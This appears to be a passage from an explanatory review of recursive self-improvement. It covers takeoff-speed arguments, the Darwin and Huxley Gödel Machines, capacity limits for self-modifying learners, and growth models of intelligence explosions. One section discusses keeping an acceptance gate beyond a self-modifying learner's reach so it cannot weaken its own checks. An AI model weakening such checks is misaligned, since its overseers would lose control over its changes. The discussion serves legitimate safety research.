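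Approximation is another way round the difficulty. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Yet researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. For protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

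Naam had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that approximate methods are faster, but warned that they can give an AI wrong answers when it is trying to improve itself. Wrong answers matter most if the AI can't check them. If it can test a new design before adopting it, an approximate method that often fails may still be useful.

Gwern also points to constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. How much a large constant factor helps depends on the problem. A computer 100 times faster can handle problems ten times as large if the running time grows with the square of the size, but only six or seven more items if the time doubles with every added item.

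Even slightly better answers can have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, at his peak chess rating of 2882, with Komodo, a 2016 chess program rated 3358. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and people have changed the planet far more than cats have, however quickly the returns to extra neurons diminish.

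These examples count against the view that a slightly superhuman AI wouldn't matter much. They don't refute Naam's claim about speed, because an AI could have large effects on the world while its own improvement slowed down. The same is true of Gwern's point about copying. A top human Go player needs at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Copying could change society quickly even if no copy ever improved itself. It affects the speed of self-improvement only if many copies can do more AI research than one.

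### The premise that would decide it

Naam offered the chip-maker Intel as evidence. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. This feedback has not caused a sudden takeoff, and the doubling time for chips stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, whereas Naam's calculation gives shrinking gains. Either the difficulty of designing better chips grew more slowly than he supposed it would for AI, or Intel kept up the pace by adding people and money and building on earlier knowledge, all of which his calculation leaves out.

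The disagreement therefore depends on how much more research each gain in research ability requires than the last. If each doubling of an AI's research ability takes four times as much work as the previous one, p is 2 and gains shrink unless resources grow. If it takes only slightly more than twice as much, p is close to 1 and gains could continue for many generations.

No theorem gives the value of p for AI research. Computer scientists can prove how difficulty grows for an exactly defined task, such as finding the shortest route through n cities, but "design a better AI" isn't defined that exactly. Researchers can choose which problems to work on, accept approximate answers and change methods when one stops working. Gwern concludes that setting a limit would require a much more detailed analysis, linking computing power to performance on real tasks and to the resources an AI could obtain.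 In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, an early reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where nobody knows the individual probabilities precisely enough to settle the answer. By 2026, Naam was looking for evidence in data from AI laboratories.

The speed of takeoff depends on the generation time as well as on p, so it would remain uncertain even if p were known. With p at 1.1, a 108-fold gain takes ten generations, which could last ten months or 20 years in total.

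## Self-improving systems that test instead of prove

In 2025, several research groups built programs that follow the Gödel machine's loop without its proofs. Such a program edits its own code, is scored on a test and uses the score to decide what to edit next. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the proofs because most changes to an AI system cannot be proven to help. Even a seemingly useful change, such as adding a tool for running tests, may confuse a programming assistant whose language model has not learned to use such tools.

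### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The DGM rewrites only the scaffold and never changes the model's trained parameters. In the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

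Each round has five steps.

1. The DGM picks a parent at random from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores have better odds, and agents that already have many working offspring have worse odds.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
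4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For an agent that solves a share a of the tasks and has n working offspring, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

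An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has offspring. Once the stronger agent has ten working offspring, while the weaker one still has none, their chances are about equal.

The DGM keeps weak agents in its archive, so a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. This happened twice among the best agent's ancestors. The agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the DGM can modify less of itself than Schmidhuber's design, which can rewrite its own search procedure.

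### What the DGM's scores show

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing a reported fault in a real software project. The DGM produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. The first agent had solved 20.0% of the sampled tasks, and the best one solved 50.0%, about as many as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used during the search. Scores often drop like this when someone picks the highest of many noisy results, though with so few tasks the drop could also be chance.

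The SWE-bench percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark as flawed. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults affect both the first agent and the best one, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than either percentage.

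Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

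The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents get better at the tasks, but the agent that edits them never improves. The system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so ordinary search accounts for more than half of the DGM's 30-point gain. The other 11 points came from letting improved agents do the editing. The similar gap on Polyglot is unlikely to be due to chance, because three runs of the full DGM there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

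Improved agents also seem to have been better at producing new agents that worked. About 51% of the full DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the first agent did all the editing. This is a small real example of the feedback in Good's argument. It doesn't test Chalmers' proportionality thesis, because it doesn't measure how much each gain in editing skill adds to the next.

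The improvements were modest engineering changes. The DGM gave its agents a tool for viewing a few lines at a time and replacing a particular string. It also had them attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. People who design coding agents make similar changes.

o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements, which weakens the experiment. The agents never saw them, and o1 was instructed not to propose anything specific to one problem, but its proposals could still have passed on some information about the tests. Results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the first agent's score, although the DGM had never used Polyglot in that run. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

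The gains also depended on the model. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot scaffold, which the DGM had developed for OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point with either Claude model. Some of the DGM's changes may therefore have made up for weaknesses specific to one model.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's link to the original design

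The Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by all its consequences, including later rewrites, while the DGM favours agents that score well now. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that an agent's high score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

They checked this by running searches to the end and finding the best score among each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, their own rating of agents had a correlation of 0.78 with that best score, compared with 0.29 for the DGM's rating. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, their rating's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, 0.51 against 0.41, though on Polyglot it is large either way.

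The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 40, while agent B passes 3 of 10 and its descendants pass 25 of 40. Other things being equal, the DGM would be more likely to build on A. The HGM rates A at 17/50, or 34%, and B at 28/50, or 56%, so it is more likely to build on B. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

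Wang and colleagues connect this method to the Gödel machine with a theorem. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the agent that the search would finally select from its lineage. The theorem shows that a program with access to the exact value of this quantity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts, and nothing the system earns along the way does.
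- An agent's expected score on a task doesn't depend on when it tries the task or on what happened before.
- Finding proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-edit uses exactly one unit of the budget.

A Gödel machine in this setting has to compare where it would end up if it accepted a new agent with where it would end up if it kept the old one. Clade metaproductivity gives a number for each outcome.

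The first two assumptions suit a coding benchmark fairly well. The third assumes away the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine, the time it takes to find a proof. The rating's exact values are also out of reach, because they depend on the results of future edits. The HGM uses rough estimates instead, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse this makes its decisions. The theorem therefore explains why the rating is worth estimating, but it doesn't show that the HGM shares the Gödel machine's optimality.

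In a direct comparison, the HGM and the DGM each started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each had 800 task attempts for testing. The HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks (56.7%) and the DGM's solved 32 (53.3%). The difference in computation was clearer, with the HGM using 517 hours of processor time and the DGM using 1,231.

Wang and colleagues then ran the HGM on all 500 tasks with 8,000 attempts and a smaller version of GPT-5, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. The leading agent designed by people, using the same model, solved one task fewer and scored 39.6%. Wang and colleagues call this human-level agent design, which means that the HGM's scaffold was about as good as one that people had built, not that the agent could program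 as well as a person.

### The successors of 2026

Later systems make more of the loop editable or search more efficiently. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 system, lets agents rewrite the procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This brings it closer to Schmidhuber's original idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which the worst of the top five agents from a system called GEA scored 58.3%, while the DGM's best agent scored 56.7%.

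A higher final score doesn't show that gains continue, because a system can level off at a higher point. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the DGM would keep improving in a longer run. The HGM gained 16.7 points in its short run and 8.2 in the run with ten times as many attempts. The smaller gain could reflect diminishing returns, but the long run used different tasks and started from a much higher score.

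The quality of the frozen model may also limit the gains. In a 2026 experiment, Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process instead of following a fixed one designed by people. This worked better than the fixed processes with a strong model but worse with a medium one.

### When a self-modifying learner can still learn

Any system that selects changes by their test scores can adopt changes that don't improve it, because if it tries enough of them, some will score well by luck. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when data remain a reliable guide for a learner that keeps changing what it is able to learn.

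They use a standard model of learning in which a learner sees examples drawn at random from a fixed source, such as emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". It chooses a rule from some family of rules and tries to make few mistakes on new examples from the same source. The family is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the source. For instance, 10,000 examples might guarantee with 95% probability that the learner's error rate is within two percentage points of that of the best rule in the family.

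Whether a family of rules is learnable depends on its capacity, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t" can label a single point either way, but with two points, no such rule can label the smaller one yes and the larger one no. The capacity of this family is therefore 1. If the rules instead label x yes when some polynomial of degree d is positive at x, the capacity is d + 1.

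Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the rules that a self-modifying learner could reach through its own edits. They prove that this set of rules is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. The proof applies a classical result in both directions.

- **If the capacity is finite**, enough examples will make the measured error of every reachable rule close to its true error. The learner can then trust its measurements whichever series of edits it makes.
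- **If the capacity is infinite**, no number of examples is enough. Suppose the learner has 100 examples. Some set of 1,000 points exists that the reachable rules can label in every possible way, so the examples reveal nothing about the 900 or more points the learner has not seen. If the true labels are random, it will get about half of those wrong, for an error rate of at least 45% on average, although some reachable rule makes no mistakes at all.

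Limiting the capacity of each version of the learner separately isn't enough. A version with just one rule has a capacity of 0, because one rule cannot label a point both ways. But an endless series of such versions could together include every possible labelling of any number of points.

In this model, the learner makes an edit only when it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. The result about capacity depends only on which rules the learner can reach, so it also applies to systems that test their edits instead. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also describe a learner that would destroy its own ability to learn. Its utility function directly rewards extra capacity, and an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit to the data is always available, so the learner keeps adding capacity for ever.

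No real computer could do this, since its memory is finite. Suppose a DGM scaffold can take up at most 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. Labelling k points in every way requires 2ᵏ different rules, so with a frozen model the capacity of all possible scaffolds is at most about 800,000. The theorem's condition holds, but the guarantee is useless in practice because measuring every possible agent to within five percentage points would take hundreds of millions of test tasks, even ignoring constant factors.

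### A gate with two conditions

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate that keeps the guarantee at a given sample size. It accepts an edit only if the new version meets two conditions:

- Its rules belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers chose in advance.
- It beats the old version by a set margin on validation data, which are examples the learner did not train on.

Suppose there are enough validation data to measure the error rate of every rule in the family to within two percentage points, and the designers want each edit to lower the true error rate by at least one point. The gate then requires the measured error rate to fall by at least five points, because measurement errors in the old and new scores could account for up to four of them.

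This also limits the number of edits. If the error rate starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 edits. To improve further, the designers would have to allow a larger family or accept smaller gains.

The gate would have rejected every edit the DGM made. If the formula's unspecified constant is 1, then with 200 test tasks, a capacity of only 10 and 95% confidence, the possible measurement error is about 25 points. An edit would have had to raise the score by more than 50 points to pass, and no DGM agent scored above 50%. The DGM's actual rule, which lets an agent into the archive even if it does worse than its parent, gives no such guarantee but allowed much more improvement.

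The guarantee also requires that the learner cannot weaken the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest keeping the gate fixed, having something outside the learner enforce it, or checking every change to the gate like any other change. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, because the check on the gate then needs protecting too. The DGM avoids this by keeping its selection procedure out of the agents' reach. A system that can edit that procedure would need some other protection.

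### Neural networks that exceed their capacity bounds

A common objection to capacity bounds is that they badly underestimate large neural networks. Many networks have enough parameters to memorise random labels for all their training examples. The bounds then guarantee nothing about new examples, yet the networks often do well on them. Researchers attribute this partly to the training process, which tends to find simpler rules, and partly to regular patterns in real data.

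Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that large networks often succeed, but reply that a self-modifying learner could keep adding capacity until its performance is no longer guaranteed, and that bounded capacity preserves a guarantee in the worst case. This is a sound defence of the theorem, but the worst case includes random labels like those in the example above. Losing a guarantee against such data is a reason for caution where failure would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that an AI trained on ordinary data would stop improving.

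### The stationarity dichotomy

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine whether gains must level off. Their main result, which they call a stationarity dichotomy, has two parts. First, if quality has a fixed maximum and every round improves the system, the gains must shrink towards zero, because together they can't exceed the distance from the starting point to the maximum. A system that starts at 50 points out of 100, for instance, can have at most 50 rounds that each add a point or more. Second, if every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any limit.

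The authors, who work at the software company OnCorps, describe the proof as elementary. They interpret the result to mean that gains level off unless the set of changes an agent can reach keeps growing. But a fixed set of possible edits is not enough to make gains level off, because the mathematics also requires a maximum on the quality of the programs those edits eventually produce. For example, the program in the discussion of Mahoney's model that prints n × t makes the same edit every time, raising n by one, yet its score grows without limit.

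The result gives no timescale either. Gains could shrink after three rounds or after a million, and they need not shrink steadily. A system could make tiny gains for ten rounds and then a large one.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the dichotomy to systems like the DGM with two further assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can extend what an agent can do while the model stays frozen. For example, an agent might write a script for running tests in isolation and use it in later rounds to check fixes it couldn't check before. The second is that each frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Under these assumptions, improvement can continue for a while as the scaffold grows, but must level off at or below the model's ceiling. Going further requires changing the model, for instance by retraining it.

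The assumption of a ceiling is the weakest part of this argument. A scaffold can contain any program, so a frozen model might write code that trains a better model and then use that model as a tool. Zhang and colleagues mention rewriting an agent's training script as a future step for the DGM. The ceiling might be very high if training a new model counts as part of the scaffold. Otherwise, the result applies only to systems that cannot train models, which leaves out the most important route to an intelligence explosion.

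Running more agents doesn't remove the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best agent's ceiling, though it may reach it sooner. Letting the agents vote could beat that ceiling if they failed on different tasks. But in an experiment with 30 agents that used models from one company, most failed the same 23 of 55 tasks.

The same experiment measured how much agents gained by revising their answers. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each fault. The stronger one gained 15.6 points on average in the first revision, 6.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third, and the weaker one gained 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3. The shrinking gains may not mean that the agents were levelling off, because the averages include tasks they had already solved, where no further gain was possible, and the unsolved tasks were harder. The experiment also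 shows little about self-improvement, because the agents revised their answers rather than their own code.

OnCorps's own programming records have a similar limitation. In 70% of the AI-assisted work sessions with more than one saved change, the changes became smaller over time. But sessions from before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so it may be how programmers normally work.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to test their explanation. It would give one frozen model increasingly capable scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep new tools. If better scaffolds let the model solve tasks that it previously couldn't solve in any number of attempts, then the scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. If the same tasks stay unsolved with every scaffold, it probably can't.

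### How well the theorems fit the systems

The theorems about tests fit the DGM and the HGM better than theorems about proofs do, but neither system meets all the assumptions.

| Assumption | Do the DGM and HGM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system knows the future of each lineage exactly | No, the HGM estimates it and the DGM doesn't try |
| Test tasks are random draws from a fixed source | Only roughly, because the systems reuse a small set of tasks |
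| The capacity of the reachable agents is finite | Yes, but it is far too large to give a useful guarantee |
| Each accepted edit improves the score by a set margin | No, both keep agents that score lower than their parents |
| Quality has a fixed maximum | Yes for a benchmark score, unknown for ability |
| Each model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise | Unknown |

The dichotomy does predict that gains on SWE-bench will eventually shrink, since no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. But they would shrink even if the agent's real ability were growing explosively, so we can infer little about takeoff from this prediction.

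In the DGM experiments, the gains tapered off quickly when the first agent did all the editing. When improved agents did the editing, the score kept rising, with the same frozen model and tasks. One would expect this if a better scaffold lets an agent reach more changes. But the result came more than a year before the dichotomy, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction, and the improved agents may just have found the same changes sooner.

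The HGM's results suggest that rating agents by their descendants picks better parents than rating them by their current scores. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine already judged rewrites in much the same way, so the results support a principle of its design. But neither the original theorems nor the later one gave the size of the improvement.

None of the theorems predicts how much each round improves the agent, which matters more for these systems than how long a round takes. The DGM ran two rounds at once, and each took about eight hours. At that pace it could produce about 500 new agents in three months, well within the time that a fast takeoff allows. Only a longer run could show whether the last few hundred would be much better than the first 80.

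## Growth equations and measured research automation

None of the theorems so far specifies how long a round of self-improvement takes. Another line of work models an AI's ability as a quantity that grows over time at some rate, as biologists model a population. Ray Solomonoff, who had founded the theory of ideal prediction that AIXI uses, published an early model of this kind in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

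Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI running on those computers takes over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling after that takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, the computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

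The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that machines can become infinitely fast in a finite time even if their speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, then ½, then 2/9, and infinitely many of them take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + …, which grows without limit, so the machines never become infinitely fast.

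Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Ord notes that real chipmakers have needed more researchers and more money for each new doubling, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture.

Yudkowsky used a version of the same sum, with a first doubling of 18 months and infinite speed after 36, but he didn't believe the number. He wanted to show that it was just as naive to forecast, as Ray Kurzweil had, that computing power would keep growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why the pace wouldn't change. Researchers who thought a million times faster than people would do about 2,400 years of thinking in 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip. But building and testing it might take much of that time,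 and faster thinking would shorten those steps much less.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about hard takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.)

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do improve one another, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

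Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have helped, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

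Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better text editor helps a researcher write but doesn't improve the researcher's brain. In 2013, he extended the argument to evolution, which produced *Homo erectus* but didn't use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations. In his view, an AI could immediately use each improvement in its thinking to search for the next. Hanson had replied in 2008 that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on their past successes any better than human teams with tools.

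Engelbart's failure is reasonable evidence that a head start in tools isn't enough, but weaker evidence about AI that does the research itself, since his tools sped up only part of his team's work. Hanson's point about small insights may still apply. If AI progress needs thousands of them and they spread easily between companies, no single system could get far ahead. Yudkowsky later moved a little in this direction because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, but he still leaned towards a takeoff inside one project.

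They disagreed less about speed than one might expect. In 1998 Hanson had modelled an economy that could run copies of human minds on computers, and found that it would double within months. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But the growth would come from the whole economy, so one project would not leave everyone else behind.

### What Yudkowsky asked for in 2013

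In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into an empirical question about how much ability an AI gains by applying its existing ability to self-improvement. Because Gödel-style objections aren't about quantities, he left them to other writers.

Yudkowsky rejected definitions of self-improvement that make an impossibility theorem easy to prove. Selmer Bringsjord, for instance, had counted a Turing machine as improving itself only if it could turn itself into a machine that computes things no Turing machine can. Yudkowsky objected that an AI doesn't have to do this to invent powerful technologies, so proving that it can't has no bearing on an intelligence explosion.

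Yudkowsky collected facts that seem to support different conclusions. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for a steady rise in their ratings. Intel's spending on research had grown exponentially, but the power of its processors had grown even faster. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky warned against picking the case that feels most like AI and extending its curve, since all the facts are true and a good model should explain them all.

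He proposed three stages of work. Researchers would first translate each person's view into explicit growth curves and list the historical facts that rule some of them out. They would then put all the views into one format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would weigh every plausible curve by its simplicity and its fit with history, and calculate how likely each outcome is. He expected this to give a few crude yes-or-no answers at most. His own answer on hard takeoff was yes, though he thought the result from an early model would probably be "Dunno".

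One of Yudkowsky's arguments for his own answer assumes that human research effort stayed constant. Suppose chips get harder to design so quickly that even AI researchers who keep speeding up can't cause an explosion. Then human engineers, whose brains never speed up, should have managed only slower-than-exponential progress, yet they kept computing power growing exponentially for decades. But human effort increased over that time, as his own fact about Intel shows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Nicholas Bloom's group showing that steady growth took more and more research effort in every industry they covered, from agriculture to semiconductors. Exponential progress in chips is therefore compatible with a steep rise in difficulty.

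*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, provided that the work done per year grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

### The growth equation

The simplest version of these models has one equation:

dx/dt = xᵏ.

Here x is ability, which starts at 1, and t is time in years. The exponent k measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth.

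With k = 0.8, the solution is x = (1 + t/5)⁵, so ability reaches 2⁵ = 32 after five years. With k = 1, growth is exponential and ability reaches about 148 after five years. With k = 1.2, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t/5)⁵, and ability becomes infinite at five years because the denominator reaches zero.

| Years | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
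| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | – |

The value of k depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, and it has to be measured because no theorem determines it. This is difficult because the three curves are too close together for the first year to tell apart with a rough measurement. The equation also needs a starting speed. If ability grew at half the rate throughout, everything in the table would take twice as long, and the third curve would reach infinity after ten years.

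The exponent k is related to the p in Naam's argument from difficulty, where designing an AI of ability x takes work proportional to xᵖ. If each AI can build on its predecessors' work, k = 2 − p, so Naam's value of p = 2 gives k = 0 and linear growth.

Economists break k down further. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, knowledge A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × Lᶫ × A¹⁻ᵇ,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent l is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, and b is above 0 if they find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, k is 1 − b, and growth is slower than exponential.

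Now let A stand for how efficiently AI programs use computers, and let AI do the research. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and k becomes 1 + l − b. With l = 0.7, automating the research raises k from 0.5 to 1.2 if b = 0.5, but only from 0.1 to 0.8 if b = 0.9. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

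The model only describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower limit because AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

In the equation with xᵏ, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth. Few people in the field, if any, expect ability to become infinite, and he takes a singularity in a model as a sign that the model will stop fitting before then. He also shows that the equation overstates how easily singular growth arises.

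If ability x grows at the rate x × log x instead, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from about 2.7, it would pass 500 million after three years and have 65 digits after five. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. But only a narrow range of continuous equations of this kind falls between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

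The range becomes much wider once the model includes generation time, the time each loop of improvement takes. Ord puts this at anywhere from seconds for a change to the software around an AI model to decades for a new way of making chips. Suppose each loop takes a year and raises ability from x to x + x². Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is explosive, but ability stays finite because only finitely many loops fit into any finite period. If ability instead grew continuously at a rate of x² per year, with no delay, it would become infinite after one year.

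Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that ability reaches infinity in a finite time, exactly when the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite total and ability eventually passes every limit. The system must fit infinitely many loops into that finite time, so the generation time, or the length of each loop, must fall towards zero. The gains from each loop can shrink, provided that their sum is infinite.

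His two examples show how sharp this is. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of the current ability. The total time grows without limit as loops are added, so growth isn't singular. In the second, the nth loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to ability, but growth is singular because ability reaches infinity after about a century. If both systems start from an ability of 1, the first system's ability has 620 digits after about two years, while the second's is only about 15 after 13 years.

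Whether growth reaches a singularity is a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be. A minimum time per improvement loop rules out a singularity, but ability can still rise very fast. Suppose each loop doubles ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before. With no minimum, ability becomes infinite after five years. If no loop can take less than a month, ability will have risen about 65,000-fold by then and will keep doubling every month.

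This resembles the course that Ord finds quite plausible. Human researchers produce exponential growth at first, and growth speeds up as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until ability approaches some ceiling. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even without this pattern. If AI simply made the research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

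### What measurements of growth can show

An observer early in a takeoff couldn't tell from the growth so far whether it was singular. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 300-fold in the first year but never reach infinity, even though the early months may look like the start of a singularity. A process could also look slow for a long time and speed up later. Ord thinks a measured k above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion.

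The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings rise by a fixed amount whenever a player's odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor, so the same progress can look steady in ratings (k = 0) and exponential in odds (k = 1). Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether growth is singular, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same time.

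Some measures can become infinite without the AI becoming much more capable in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete tasks of that length half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the model never fails at tasks like those in the test, and it might still be bad at learning something new.

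### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their condition multiplies three numbers, each of which is a percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

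(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. To estimate the return to research, they compare two recent growth rates. The efficiency of AI algorithms roughly tripled each year, meaning that the same result needed a third of the computation. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Data on model training show that a one-point gain in the index requires algorithms roughly 15% more efficient. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

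There is very little evidence on how much AI helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and assume that AI had not yet made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Engineers in a 2026 Anthropic survey estimated that Claude made them about four times as fast. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

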